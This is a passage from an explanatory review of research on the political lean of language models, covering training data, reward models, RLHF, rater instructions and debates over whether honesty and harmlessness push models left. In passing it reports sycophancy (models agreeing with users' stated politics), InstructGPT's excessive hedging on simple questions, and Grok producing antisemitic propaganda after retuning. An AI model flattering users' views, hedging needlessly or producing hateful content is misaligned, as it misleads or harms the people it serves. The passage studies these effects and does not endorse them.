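The gun law is the clearest case, because the summary has little basis in the original and resembles the American right's campaigning against gun control. A collection with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents can still contain a lot of writing in favour of gun rights, and a prompt about a gun law can lead a base model to continue in that style. The data can therefore shift answers left on one subject and right on another.

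### Changing the text

The most direct way to test whether text causes a model's positions would be to train the same model from scratch on several politically different mixtures of text. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes each mixture as a treatment whose effect researchers could measure, but notes that retraining a model for every mixture is often infeasible. Researchers can instead continue pretraining an existing model on selected text, which takes less computation.

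Feng and colleagues collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and from the discussion site Reddit, making six collections of similar size. They filtered out probable hate speech and trained a separate copy of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each collection. Then they gave the copies the Political Compass Test.

Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models toward the politics of that text. The largest shift the paper highlights came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. The experiment shows that partisan text can change a model's answers, but both models are tiny by current standards, and the test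 has the weaknesses of other forced-choice questionnaires.

A later experiment compared different kinds of text more carefully. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
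- a random sample of Chinese web pages, without articles of either kind

The researchers then gave every version the same standard post-training in English and asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table summarises how each version answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents.

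| Additional text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Random web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state media | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted articles | No, it is a democracy |

This is strong evidence that the content of the text matters. The scripted and unscripted articles were in the same language and covered similar events, so neither the language nor the topics can explain their different effects. The effect also persisted after post-training. It was strongest in Chinese, but also appeared in languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and to some extent in English.

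Similar text is common in real training data. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large open dataset, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. That is about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied much of the text. State media also often put their articles online for free, while many other publishers restrict access.

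Commercial models have probably trained on such text too. Several GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of typical state-media phrases when given the first ten words. In a separate test, nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers about China without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China.

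Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Compared with their answers in English, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom. These countries differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that press freedom caused the difference, but it is what the Chinese experiment would lead us to expect.

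The size of the effect in commercial models is unknown. Llama 2 had trained on little Chinese before the experiment, so there wasn't much to counteract the new articles. The articles also came at the end of pretraining, where they may have had more influence than if they had been mixed into trillions of other words. Training text isn't the only source of such biases, either. When Bladon and Bent tested Qwen in English, only the chat version showed a preference for China, which suggests that the preference came from post-training.

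These experiments show that political text can change a model's answers, but they can't show how much of the usual centre-left orientation comes from training on roughly twice as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents. To find out, researchers would have to train a large model on politically balanced text and compare it with one trained on the usual mixture.

### What reward models inherit

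Pretraining can continue to influence a model even while developers train it on human preferences. In an idealised version of RLHF, the final probability of an answer is proportional to

base probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's score from the reward model and β sets how strongly the score counts. Suppose a base model prefers answer A to answer B by 4 to 1, but the reward model scores B one point higher. If β = 1, the final odds are 4/e, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. The original preference is weaker but hasn't disappeared.

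The reward model can also have a bias from pretraining, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

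In an earlier test of this kind, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and one based on Llama gave its highest to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while those based on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends".

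The models also ranked moral words differently. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and purity lower. Neither pattern matches the usual difference between liberals and conservatives. When the question asked for something bad, the results for authority, loyalty and purity were inconsistent.

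Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between achievement and relationships in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more.

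Reward models based on Qwen still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly from each other after more than 630,000, although that team's method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't a position on taxes or immigration. Llama and Gemma differ in size and design as well as training text, so the text may not explain the whole gap. But the experiments with identical comparisons show that the same human preferences can produce reward models with different values, depending on which language model the developers started from.

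## What does human feedback change?

Human feedback can change a model's politics even when the raters aren't judging politics, because the two answers they compare usually differ in several ways.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose someone asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and the model writes two answers.

- Answer A: "Yes. Many people work full time and still can't pay their rent, and a higher minimum wage would help them."
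- Answer B: "No. Employers would hire fewer people, as anyone who understands basic economics can see."

The rater finds B condescending and picks A. The developers then train the reward model on this choice, using the loss

loss = −ln(probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice) = ln(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The table shows what might happen after training on this comparison and many like it.

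| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score of B | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Predicted probability that the rater picks A | 45% | 69% |
| Loss | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Suppose raters prefer a polite answer that supports a higher minimum wage to a rude one that opposes it. The data records which answer they preferred but not why, so the reward model could lower its loss by giving higher scores to polite answers, to support for a higher minimum wage, or to both. Raters would also have to see polite arguments against the increase and rude arguments for it before the data could separate the two. If most of the polite answers they see support the increase, the reward model will probably learn to favour both politeness and that position.

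Developers then train the chat model to maximise the average of

r − k × ln(new probability / old probability).

The second term is the penalty for drifting from the original model, and k sets its strength. Each answer's best new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(r/k), which is the earlier idealised formula with β = 1/k. If the model originally gave answers like A 40% of the time and answers like B 60% of the time, the share of answers like A rises to 77% with k = 0.5, but only to 50% with k = 2. The same raters' opinions can therefore change a model a lot or a little, depending on k.

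A rater who opposes minimum wages might have picked B despite its tone, so raters' own politics can affect the result. Written guidelines can affect it too. If raters have to reward politeness, A may win even among those who disagree with it. If they have to reward balance, an answer that sets out both sides might beat A and B.

The choice of prompts also matters. If no prompt mentions the minimum wage, the model's answer about it can change only through what the reward model has learned from other subjects. And since the model usually writes both of the answers being compared, raters can't reward an argument it never makes.

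### The raters and their instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. To save money, it usually had only one contractor compare the answers to a given prompt.

OpenAI chose contractors who did well on a test of how they handled sensitive content, partly by checking how often they agreed with the researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

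The researchers who trained InstructGPT told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged too much, sometimes even on simple questions. An instruction like this could make a model more neutral on political questions without mentioning politics.

The contractors wrote some of the prompts, and OpenAI's customers supplied the rest. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was in English.

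The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in those four groups and 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the remaining group. The contractors' tastes were therefore broadly similar, at least under the same instructions. But few of the prompts were political, so the contractors could still have disagreed about politics.

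*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, reports that about 53% of the contractors were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, 75% were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. These figures don't fit the idea that American liberals simply passed their views on to the model. Neuman and colleagues suggest that the guidelines matter more, since raters outside the West usually follow rules written by Western organisations.

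The raters also differ from project to project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey were more likely to be White and American. *Decoding Alignment* found no such information from OpenAI for GPT-4 and later models.

Even if we had detailed information about raters, their choices might not reflect what they believe. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority's judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistencies also leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more ratings wouldn't cancel them out.

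Human raters now supply only part of the feedback. Developers often use another model to compare answers. They also train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. These checks involve no political judgment, but the training could still affect a model's politics indirectly.

### Early findings

In 2022, Perez and colleagues, from Anthropic and two other organisations, ran one of the first large tests of how RLHF affects a model's political views. They had a language model write many statements that a liberal or a conservative, for example, would agree with, and people checked a sample. They tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, with different amounts of RLHF.

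According to *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the study, RLHF made the models agree more with both liberal and conservative statements, but the liberal increase was larger, so the net shift was to the left. The models also agreed more with both Christian and atheist statements, which suggests that part of the change was a general tendency to agree. Larger models responded to the training faster, but size otherwise had little effect on these opinions, if the blog is right that the paper mislabelled the relevant graph.

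The usual training against harmful answers can't explain the shift in these models, because they were rewarded only for helpfulness. Astral Codex Ten suggests that raters rewarded kind and helpful answers, and that the models learned to answer every question as a kind, helpful person would. If kindness is associated with liberal views in text, the models could become more liberal without any rater rewarding a liberal opinion. This could also explain why the models moved towards Buddhism, which raters had little reason to reward. The explanation is the blog's guess, and the study didn't test it.

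Perez and colleagues also had the models answer users who introduced themselves as, for example, a liberal from Chicago or a conservative from Texas. Larger models were more likely to agree with the user. RLHF made little difference to this tendency, so it seems to have been present before the feedback.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with Americans who had taken surveys by the Pew Research Center. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options,

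agreement = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

where the distance is the average number of steps between options needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four options, a group splits evenly between the first two, and the model always picks the first. Half of the model's answers would have to move by one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the agreement is about 0.83.

The table gives the average agreement for a base model and a model tuned with human feedback from each company.

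| Americans who call themselves | OpenAI, base | OpenAI, tuned | AI21, base | AI21, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's base model was closest to moderates, and its tuned model was closest to liberals. But the tuned model was further from every group, including liberals, than the base model was. It usually gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, such as approving of Joe Biden. Real groups are more divided, so a model that almost always gives the same answer can't match any of them closely. The tuned model matched conservatives better on some topics, such as religion.

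AI21's tuned model changed much less and was still closest to moderates, so tuning doesn't always shift a model far to the left. Santurkar and colleagues had to rely on the companies' incomplete descriptions of their models, so other differences between the base and tuned versions may have contributed to the changes.

OpenAI's tuned models also agreed more with educated, high-income Americans, while base models agreed more with those on low incomes. Santurkar and colleagues note that this partly matches the demographics of the InstructGPT contractors, most of whom were young and had degrees. Almost none were over 65, and all nine models represented that age group poorly. But the lack of older raters can't explain the poor representation in base models, which had no raters. The tuned models they tested may also have had different raters from InstructGPT's.

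### When do a model's positions change?

Models are usually trained on example conversations before they are trained on preference comparisons, so comparing only the first and last versions can't separate the effects of the two stages. Bhatia and colleagues therefore measured the positions of small Llama and Qwen models repeatedly during both stages.

Most of the change came early in the stage where models train on example conversations. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of this stage. The models largely copied the patterns in their training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, supported the position in question.

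The neutral answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. Feedback on one model can therefore influence another that trains on the first model's conversations, even if the second model's developers collect no human feedback themselves.

The researchers then trained the models on two public sets of preference comparisons, using three methods: PPO, the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT; direct preference optimization (DPO); and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on one of the sets, UltraFeedback.

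| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes in this stage as minimal. That fits DPO's effect on support, but SimPO's effect on climate change seems larger than that. All nine changes are towards support, which on these topics is usually the left-wing position. However, DPO increased opposition about as much as support, or more, so it mainly made the answers less neutral. The ratings in UltraFeedback came from an AI model, so the effects of training on it aren't direct evidence about human raters.

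Bhatia and colleagues say the changes are small because the preferred and rejected answers in most comparisons differ in style, length or tone but take much the same position. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then made two versions of the data, with the supportive answer always marked as preferred in one and the opposing answer in the other.

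On immigration, PPO still changed the small Llama model's support by no more than 0.02, whether supportive or opposing answers were preferred, because its penalty kept the model close to the earlier version. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, as in the minimum wage example. DPO greatly increased support when supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when opposing answers were. SimPO had a smaller effect than DPO, increasing support by 0.15.

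Raters could therefore change a model's politics if they consistently preferred one side and the comparisons offered a clear choice between sides. The public comparisons rarely offer that choice, so raters' politics are unlikely to be the main reason that models trained on those comparisons hold the positions they do. This may not apply to large commercial models, because companies use their own data and settings, and may deliberately include political comparisons.

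### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

Neuman and colleagues make the clearest claim that later training pushes a model left. They gave 12 questionnaires to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change on each as a percentage of the scale's range, counting negative values as a move to the left. The average change was −11%.

| Scale and range | Base | Chat | Change |
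|---|---|---|---|
| Pew ideology (−10 to 10) | −10 | −10 | 0% |
| Placing oneself from left to right (1–7) | 5 | 4 | −14% |
| Government services (1–7)* | 4.5 | 5 | −7% |
| Views on Black Americans (1–7) | 3.6 | 4 | +6% |
| Sexism (5–25)* | 5 | 24 | −95% |
| Empathy (2–10) | 2 | 5 | +33% |
| Right-wing authoritarianism (8–72) | 68 | 40 | −43% |
| Social dominance orientation (8–56) | 26 | 25 | −2% |
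| General system justification (8–72) | 39 | 34 | −8% |
| Economic system justification (17–153) | 100 | 70 | −22% |
| Machiavellianism (20–140) | 89 | 100 | +9% |
| Party identification (1–7) | 3 | 4 | +14% |

\* Higher scores are more liberal on these two scales.

The sexism scale accounts for most of the average shift. Without it, the chat version is only about 3% more liberal. Without the authoritarianism scale as well, it is about 1% more conservative. Scores moved left on seven scales, moved right on four and stayed the same on one.

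The base model's totals of 5 on sexism and 2 on empathy are the lowest possible, and it could have got them by giving the same response to every item. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and the chat version did so for 1,156 of them.

The chat version scored 40 on authoritarianism, exactly the midpoint of the scale. It also scored at the midpoint on left-right self-placement, party identification and views about Black Americans. So on a third of the scales, training moved the model to neutral. Whether this counts as a shift to the left or to the right depends on which side the base model started on.

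Both scores for social dominance orientation (SDO) are below the midpoint of 32, so both versions of this one small model gave answers mildly opposed to ranking some groups above others.

Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chat models to estimate how they would have answered without fine-tuning. On average, the models estimated that fine-tuning had made them more liberal, by about as much as in the Llama comparison. But as the researchers acknowledge, models have no record of how each stage of training changed them, so the match adds little evidence.

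Tam examined the internal activity of the same two versions of Llama. The model processes text in 32 layers, and its activity after layer 18 is a list of 4,096 numbers. In earlier work, she had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. This sum is the partisan score, with positive scores on the Republican side. The weights define a "partisan direction" inside the model.

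Across Tam's 84 unfinished sentences, the base model's scores ranged from −0.500, for the sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, to 1.253, for the one about the Heritage Foundation. The spread was about 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the chat version.

However, Tam had learned the partisan direction from the chat model, so she warns that the base model's scores on it can't be taken as a measure of how left- or right-wing the base model is. The smaller spread shows only that the chat model's activity varied less along this direction. Measuring how much partisan difference the training removed would require a separate direction for the base model.

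The chat model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers favoured neither party. Tam traced about two thirds of that score to a constant that reflects the average tweet in her data. Most of the rest came from a pattern associated with formal, numbered writing, which Republicans in her data used more often. A score inside a model can therefore fall on one party's side without the text being partisan.

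She also found five patterns that corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some were active in the base model, but none was active in the chat model on any of the 84 prompts. When she strengthened the anti-Biden pattern, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still described them neutrally.

Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to what the model writes. "Cut" may be too strong, because in her earlier work, pushing the chat model along the full partisan direction produced partisan text and even reversed its stance. Strengthening one pattern may have been too weak an intervention to overcome the model's tendency to give balanced answers.

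Neither of these studies can show what human feedback did on its own. Both compared Llama 3.1 only before and after all of Meta's post-training, which combined example conversations with several rounds of preference training.

### Why studies of base and chat models disagree

Lerner and Yvon conclude that instruction tuning hardly affects how fairly models treat political parties. Neuman and colleagues measured something different, the models' liberal lean, and find that fine-tuning increases it.

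| What the researchers measured | Study | Difference after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of different parties' texts | Lerner and Yvon | Almost none, with a correlation of 0.99 |
| Forced choices between answers | Santurkar and colleagues; Neuman and colleagues | Closer to liberals for OpenAI, little change for AI21, mixed for Llama |
| Open answers | Bhatia and colleagues; Tam | More neutral or more supportive, depending on the training data; balanced for Llama 3.1 8B |
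| Internal activity | Tam | Scores vary less, but partisan structure remains |

An invented example shows how these results can all hold for one model. Suppose a base model argues for a higher minimum wage 60% of the time and against it 40% of the time. After post-training, it gives a balanced answer 80% of the time, argues for a higher minimum wage 15% of the time and argues against it 5% of the time. Its open answers are now much less partisan. But if a questionnaire rules out balanced answers and the model chooses between the other two in the same proportion, it will pick the left-wing option 75% of the time, up from 60%. It may still predict the next words of a party's speech as well as before.

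Fine-tuning can therefore have little effect on how well a model predicts party texts and still create a political lean in its answers to forced-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B's open answers became more balanced after fine-tuning, but many of the chat models in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay test still leaned left.

Forced-choice questions can also make post-training look more influential than it is. If a base model answers almost at random and post-training teaches it to answer the question, a lean it already had can show up for the first time. This may be why the base models Rozado tested leaned slightly left on every measure except the questionnaires.

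But post-training can change a model's positions. Bhatia and colleagues produced different stances on immigration from the same base model by changing only the example conversations. Six of the seven models in Bladon and Bent's study shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. Ceron and colleagues assume that pretraining dominates and later training mostly refines the result, "unless alignment is intentional". That exception could matter for commercial models, since their developers often intend to change how they answer political questions.

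To isolate the effect of raters' politics, researchers would have to start with one model already trained on example conversations and give Democratic and Republican raters the same pairs of answers and the same guidelines. They could then train a separate copy of the model on each group's choices and compare the copies on all four measures.

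## Does training a model to be harmless and honest push it left?

Developers often say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. He thinks researchers who call this lean a problem are in effect arguing against alignment, the effort to make models act on human values.

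Hagendorff argues that training a model to be harmless and training it to be honest both push it left. To make models harmless, developers train them to avoid hate speech, harassment and prejudice. He connects these aims with care and fairness, the moral foundations that liberals emphasise. He points out that developers don't tell their models to honour authority or tradition, so nothing offsets this effect. To make models honest, developers train them to follow the best evidence or the consensus of experts. Parts of the right reject that consensus on climate change and vaccines, so an honest model will disagree with them.

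Hagendorff also assumes that the lean mostly enters during post-training. But Ceron et al. and Rozado found that base models already show much of the same pattern. Training for harmlessness and honesty is therefore unlikely to cause the whole lean, but it could add to it.

### Reward models trained on facts

The most direct test of the claim about truth used older, small models. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then measured the models' political bias (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024).

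They used four sets of training data:

- science questions
- claims about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia
- questions designed to draw out false answers
- about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods generated by GPT-4 and Gemini

They trained a separate reward model for each of the 12 combinations of dataset and base model. The base models were three sizes of Pythia, an open model, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

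For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement supports a woman's right to choose an abortion, and the right-leaning one calls for abortion to be illegal because it takes a human life. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

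The researchers estimated an overall lean and an adjustment for each topic. The table shows the sum of the two for some of the topics. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
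| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Health care | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Hagendorff cites this experiment and suggests that the models leaned left because they accepted the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health. The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. The models trained on facts preferred the left-leaning statements much more strongly on unions than on climate change, even though there is no scientific consensus on how much power unions should have. They had almost no preference on health care.

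### Why did training on facts favour the left?

Political content in the training data probably can't explain much of the result. Fulay and colleagues searched for it, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed what they found before training.

The models could also have learned a writing style. If false statements contained more words like "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a model could score the right-leaning ones lower because of those words. To check, the researchers trained a simple model that only counts short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean after training on the generated facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. For the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the larger models.

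However, counting words can miss differences in tone. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that scored upbeat sentences higher would appear to lean left on that pair.

Another possibility is that the base models already associated truth with left-leaning statements. Pythia's pretraining data contained far more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Training on facts might teach a model to reward statements that sound like its more reliable sources. In *Identifying Political Bias in AI* (Communications of the ACM), Fulay's team considers this kind of explanation, as well as the possibility that no dataset is completely objective.

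The remaining explanation is that the facts favour the left. This experiment can't establish that, because many of the statements, such as "abortion should be illegal", are about values and can't be marked true or false. The experiment also had no comparison models trained on another goal, such as politeness, so we don't know how much of the lean came from training on truth in particular.

*Large Means Left* (2025) also found that larger models lean further left, using the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice website. Models with 32 billion parameters had an average bias score of 14%, and larger ones averaged 22%. Larger models learn more facts, but they also learn more of the associations in their training text, so the effect of size doesn't show which of these causes the lean.

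In the later study *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) looked for the link between truth and politics inside a model. They trained classifiers to tell from the internal activity of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B whether a statement was true. The training statements were uncontroversial, such as the true statement that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film and the false one that it is a romantic comedy. The researchers then applied the classifiers to 360 contested claims about subjects such as climate change, election fraud and COVID-19.

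With no system prompt, the classifiers rated most of the liberal claims as true. One type gave them a median probability of 86%. But when the system prompt told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median fell well below 50% for all three types, although the classifiers remained mostly accurate on ordinary facts.

The model's default activity therefore links truth with liberal claims, but a single sentence in the prompt can reverse the link. An association learned from text explains this better than a fixed connection between truth and the left. A defender of Hagendorff could reply that the prompt only made the model imitate a conservative, and that some liberal claims, such as those about climate change, are rated true because they are true.

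### Do the facts favour one side?

In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman takes up the comedian Stephen Colbert's joke that "reality has a well-known liberal bias". He thinks that models usually summarise expert opinion fairly well on questions such as climate change and tax cuts, and that their answers look left-wing because Republicans have rejected expert opinion. When he asked Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves, its AI summaries answered that human activity is the main cause of climate change and that tax cuts rarely, if ever, pay for themselves.

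He uses this to explain why Elon Musk's attempt to make Grok less "politically correct" ended with the chatbot producing antisemitic propaganda. He argues that the only way to move it right was to make it accept conspiracy theories. He sees no way to make an AI friendly to Donald Trump's movement without making it "vile and insane".

Krugman's claim goes too far if it is about conservatism in general. Rozado trained a model on right-wing material, and its policy recommendations were mostly right-leaning, as he intended. In the Swedish study of writing tasks, Grok 4.3 was more conservative than its rivals on migration and crime, which are ordinary policy disputes. If Krugman means only Trump's movement, his argument doesn't explain why models also prefer the left on questions where mainstream conservatives accept the evidence.

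Conservatives can also point to facts that favour their side. Chris House argues that the facts of economics do so, citing, for example, the finding that taxing wages makes people work slightly less. In *Do the economic facts have a conservative bias?* (Noahpinion, 2014), the economist Noah Smith sees some truth in House's argument but doubts the general claim.

The choice of questions can decide which side looks better informed. WNYC Studios' *Everyone rejects inconvenient facts* describes a survey in which the economist Daniel Klein found that conservatives knew more about economics than liberals. Some of the survey's eight statements challenged liberal assumptions, but none challenged conservative ones, so he ran a second survey to correct this. The Mershon Center's *Both liberals, conservatives can have science bias* (2015) reports that conservatives trusted science less after reading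 facts about climate change and evolution, while liberals trusted it less after reading about fracking and nuclear power.

According to Grist's *Why there is no liberal equivalent to climate change denial*, Krugman replies that liberals and conservatives may be alike in laboratory experiments but aren't in politics. In a 2013 Pew poll, only 23% of Republicans agreed that human activity was causing climate change, and he sees no rejection of science on that scale among liberals. Levi, in *Liberal Bias and Climate Science*, adds that critics who accuse liberals of denying science often confuse science with values and judgement. For example, someone can accept the evidence on nuclear safety and still oppose nuclear power because it costs too much.

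The same distinction also helps conservatives. Someone can accept that a tax cut won't pay for itself and still want it, because they prefer a smaller state. *Does reality have a liberal bias?* (2026), a post by the left-leaning biologist Jerry Coyne on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues more generally that no ideology follows from the facts alone.

To see how much difference honesty could make, suppose a questionnaire has 100 questions. Twenty have factual answers, which favour the left on 14 and the right on 6, and the other 80 are about values. An honest model that splits the values questions evenly would give 54 left-wing answers and 46 right-wing ones. Even if all 20 facts favoured the left, it would give only 60 left-wing answers. In the sycophancy audit, models were closer to the Democrats on at least 75% of the questions that divide the parties. Honesty could explain a lean that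 large only if far more political questions had factual answers.

A different conservative answer is that models would lean left whichever side was right. *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, from the finance newsletter Capital Gains, gives the example of a student with a gift for understanding taxes. She may become a tax lawyer if she is conservative and wants to support a family, or a journalist who writes about how the rich avoid tax if she is progressive. As a journalist, she will write far more of the text that models learn from.

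The newsletter also argues that people who want change have to describe and defend it, while people content with the status quo often don't write about it. In 1986, few Americans wrote against gay marriage because few people were proposing it. When opponents started writing, they were responding to arguments supporters had already framed.

This account fits the surplus of left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues counted, but it is still a conjecture about why people write. It explains why a model's agreement with the left is poor evidence that the left's views are correct, though it doesn't show that any of those views are wrong.

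### Whose harm counts?

The claim about harm has a different weakness, because people disagree about what is harmful, and an instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle who is right. Opponents of abortion believe it kills someone, and supporters of abortion rights believe a ban harms women. A shorter prison sentence spares the prisoner but may expose other people to more crime. Easier divorce helps people leave violent marriages, but many conservatives worry that family breakdown harms children.

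Harrison (2025), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, gives an example from a study of how users perceive models' answers. A model from Alibaba argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. The same concern about harm could support the death penalty if a model gave more weight to future victims.

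Kozlowski and colleagues found that Llama's moral judgments also depend on the perspective it takes. They trained classifiers on everyday moral examples, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick, then tested them on actions related to abortion, guns and other disputed subjects. With no system prompt, the classifiers classified nearly all the liberal positions as acceptable. For conservative positions, the median probability they gave for "acceptable" was 3–21% when the model responded as a liberal and 67–97% when it responded as a conservative.

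Hagendorff could reply that developers use the liberal understanding of harm in practice. This is plausible for rules against hate speech, but those rules have little to do with tax rates or health insurance, where models also lean left. A model can argue for lower immigration without insulting immigrants. And in the 2022 tests by Perez and colleagues, models moved left without any training for harmlessness.

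Hagendorff argues that left-wing values prevent harm, citing studies that link left-wing governments with lower military spending, less inequality and longer lives. These are correlations, and wealth could explain some of the link with longer lives, since richer American states tend to vote Democratic and richer people tend to live longer. Counting lower inequality as a benefit also assumes a value that many on the right don't share. Even if left-wing governments did get better results, that would be weak evidence of how training changes a model, because raters don't look up data on these results when they compare two answers.

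Developers could also define harmlessness and honesty differently. Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative framework might include loyalty, tradition and free speech, and that current alignment work leaves these out. A developer could tell a model to respect parents' authority, or to count the suppression of lawful opinions as a harm. Conservatives also appeal to truth. The Trump administration's order on "woke AI" requires models to be "truth-seeking", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* But the order also treats concepts such as systemic racism as ideological bias, so it has a political slant too.

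Hagendorff is right that no set of aims is free of values, but that doesn't mean every reasonable set is left-wing. His claim that training a model to be harmless and honest must push it left depends on what developers currently mean by "harmless", and they could change that.

### Does a balanced model refute "must"?

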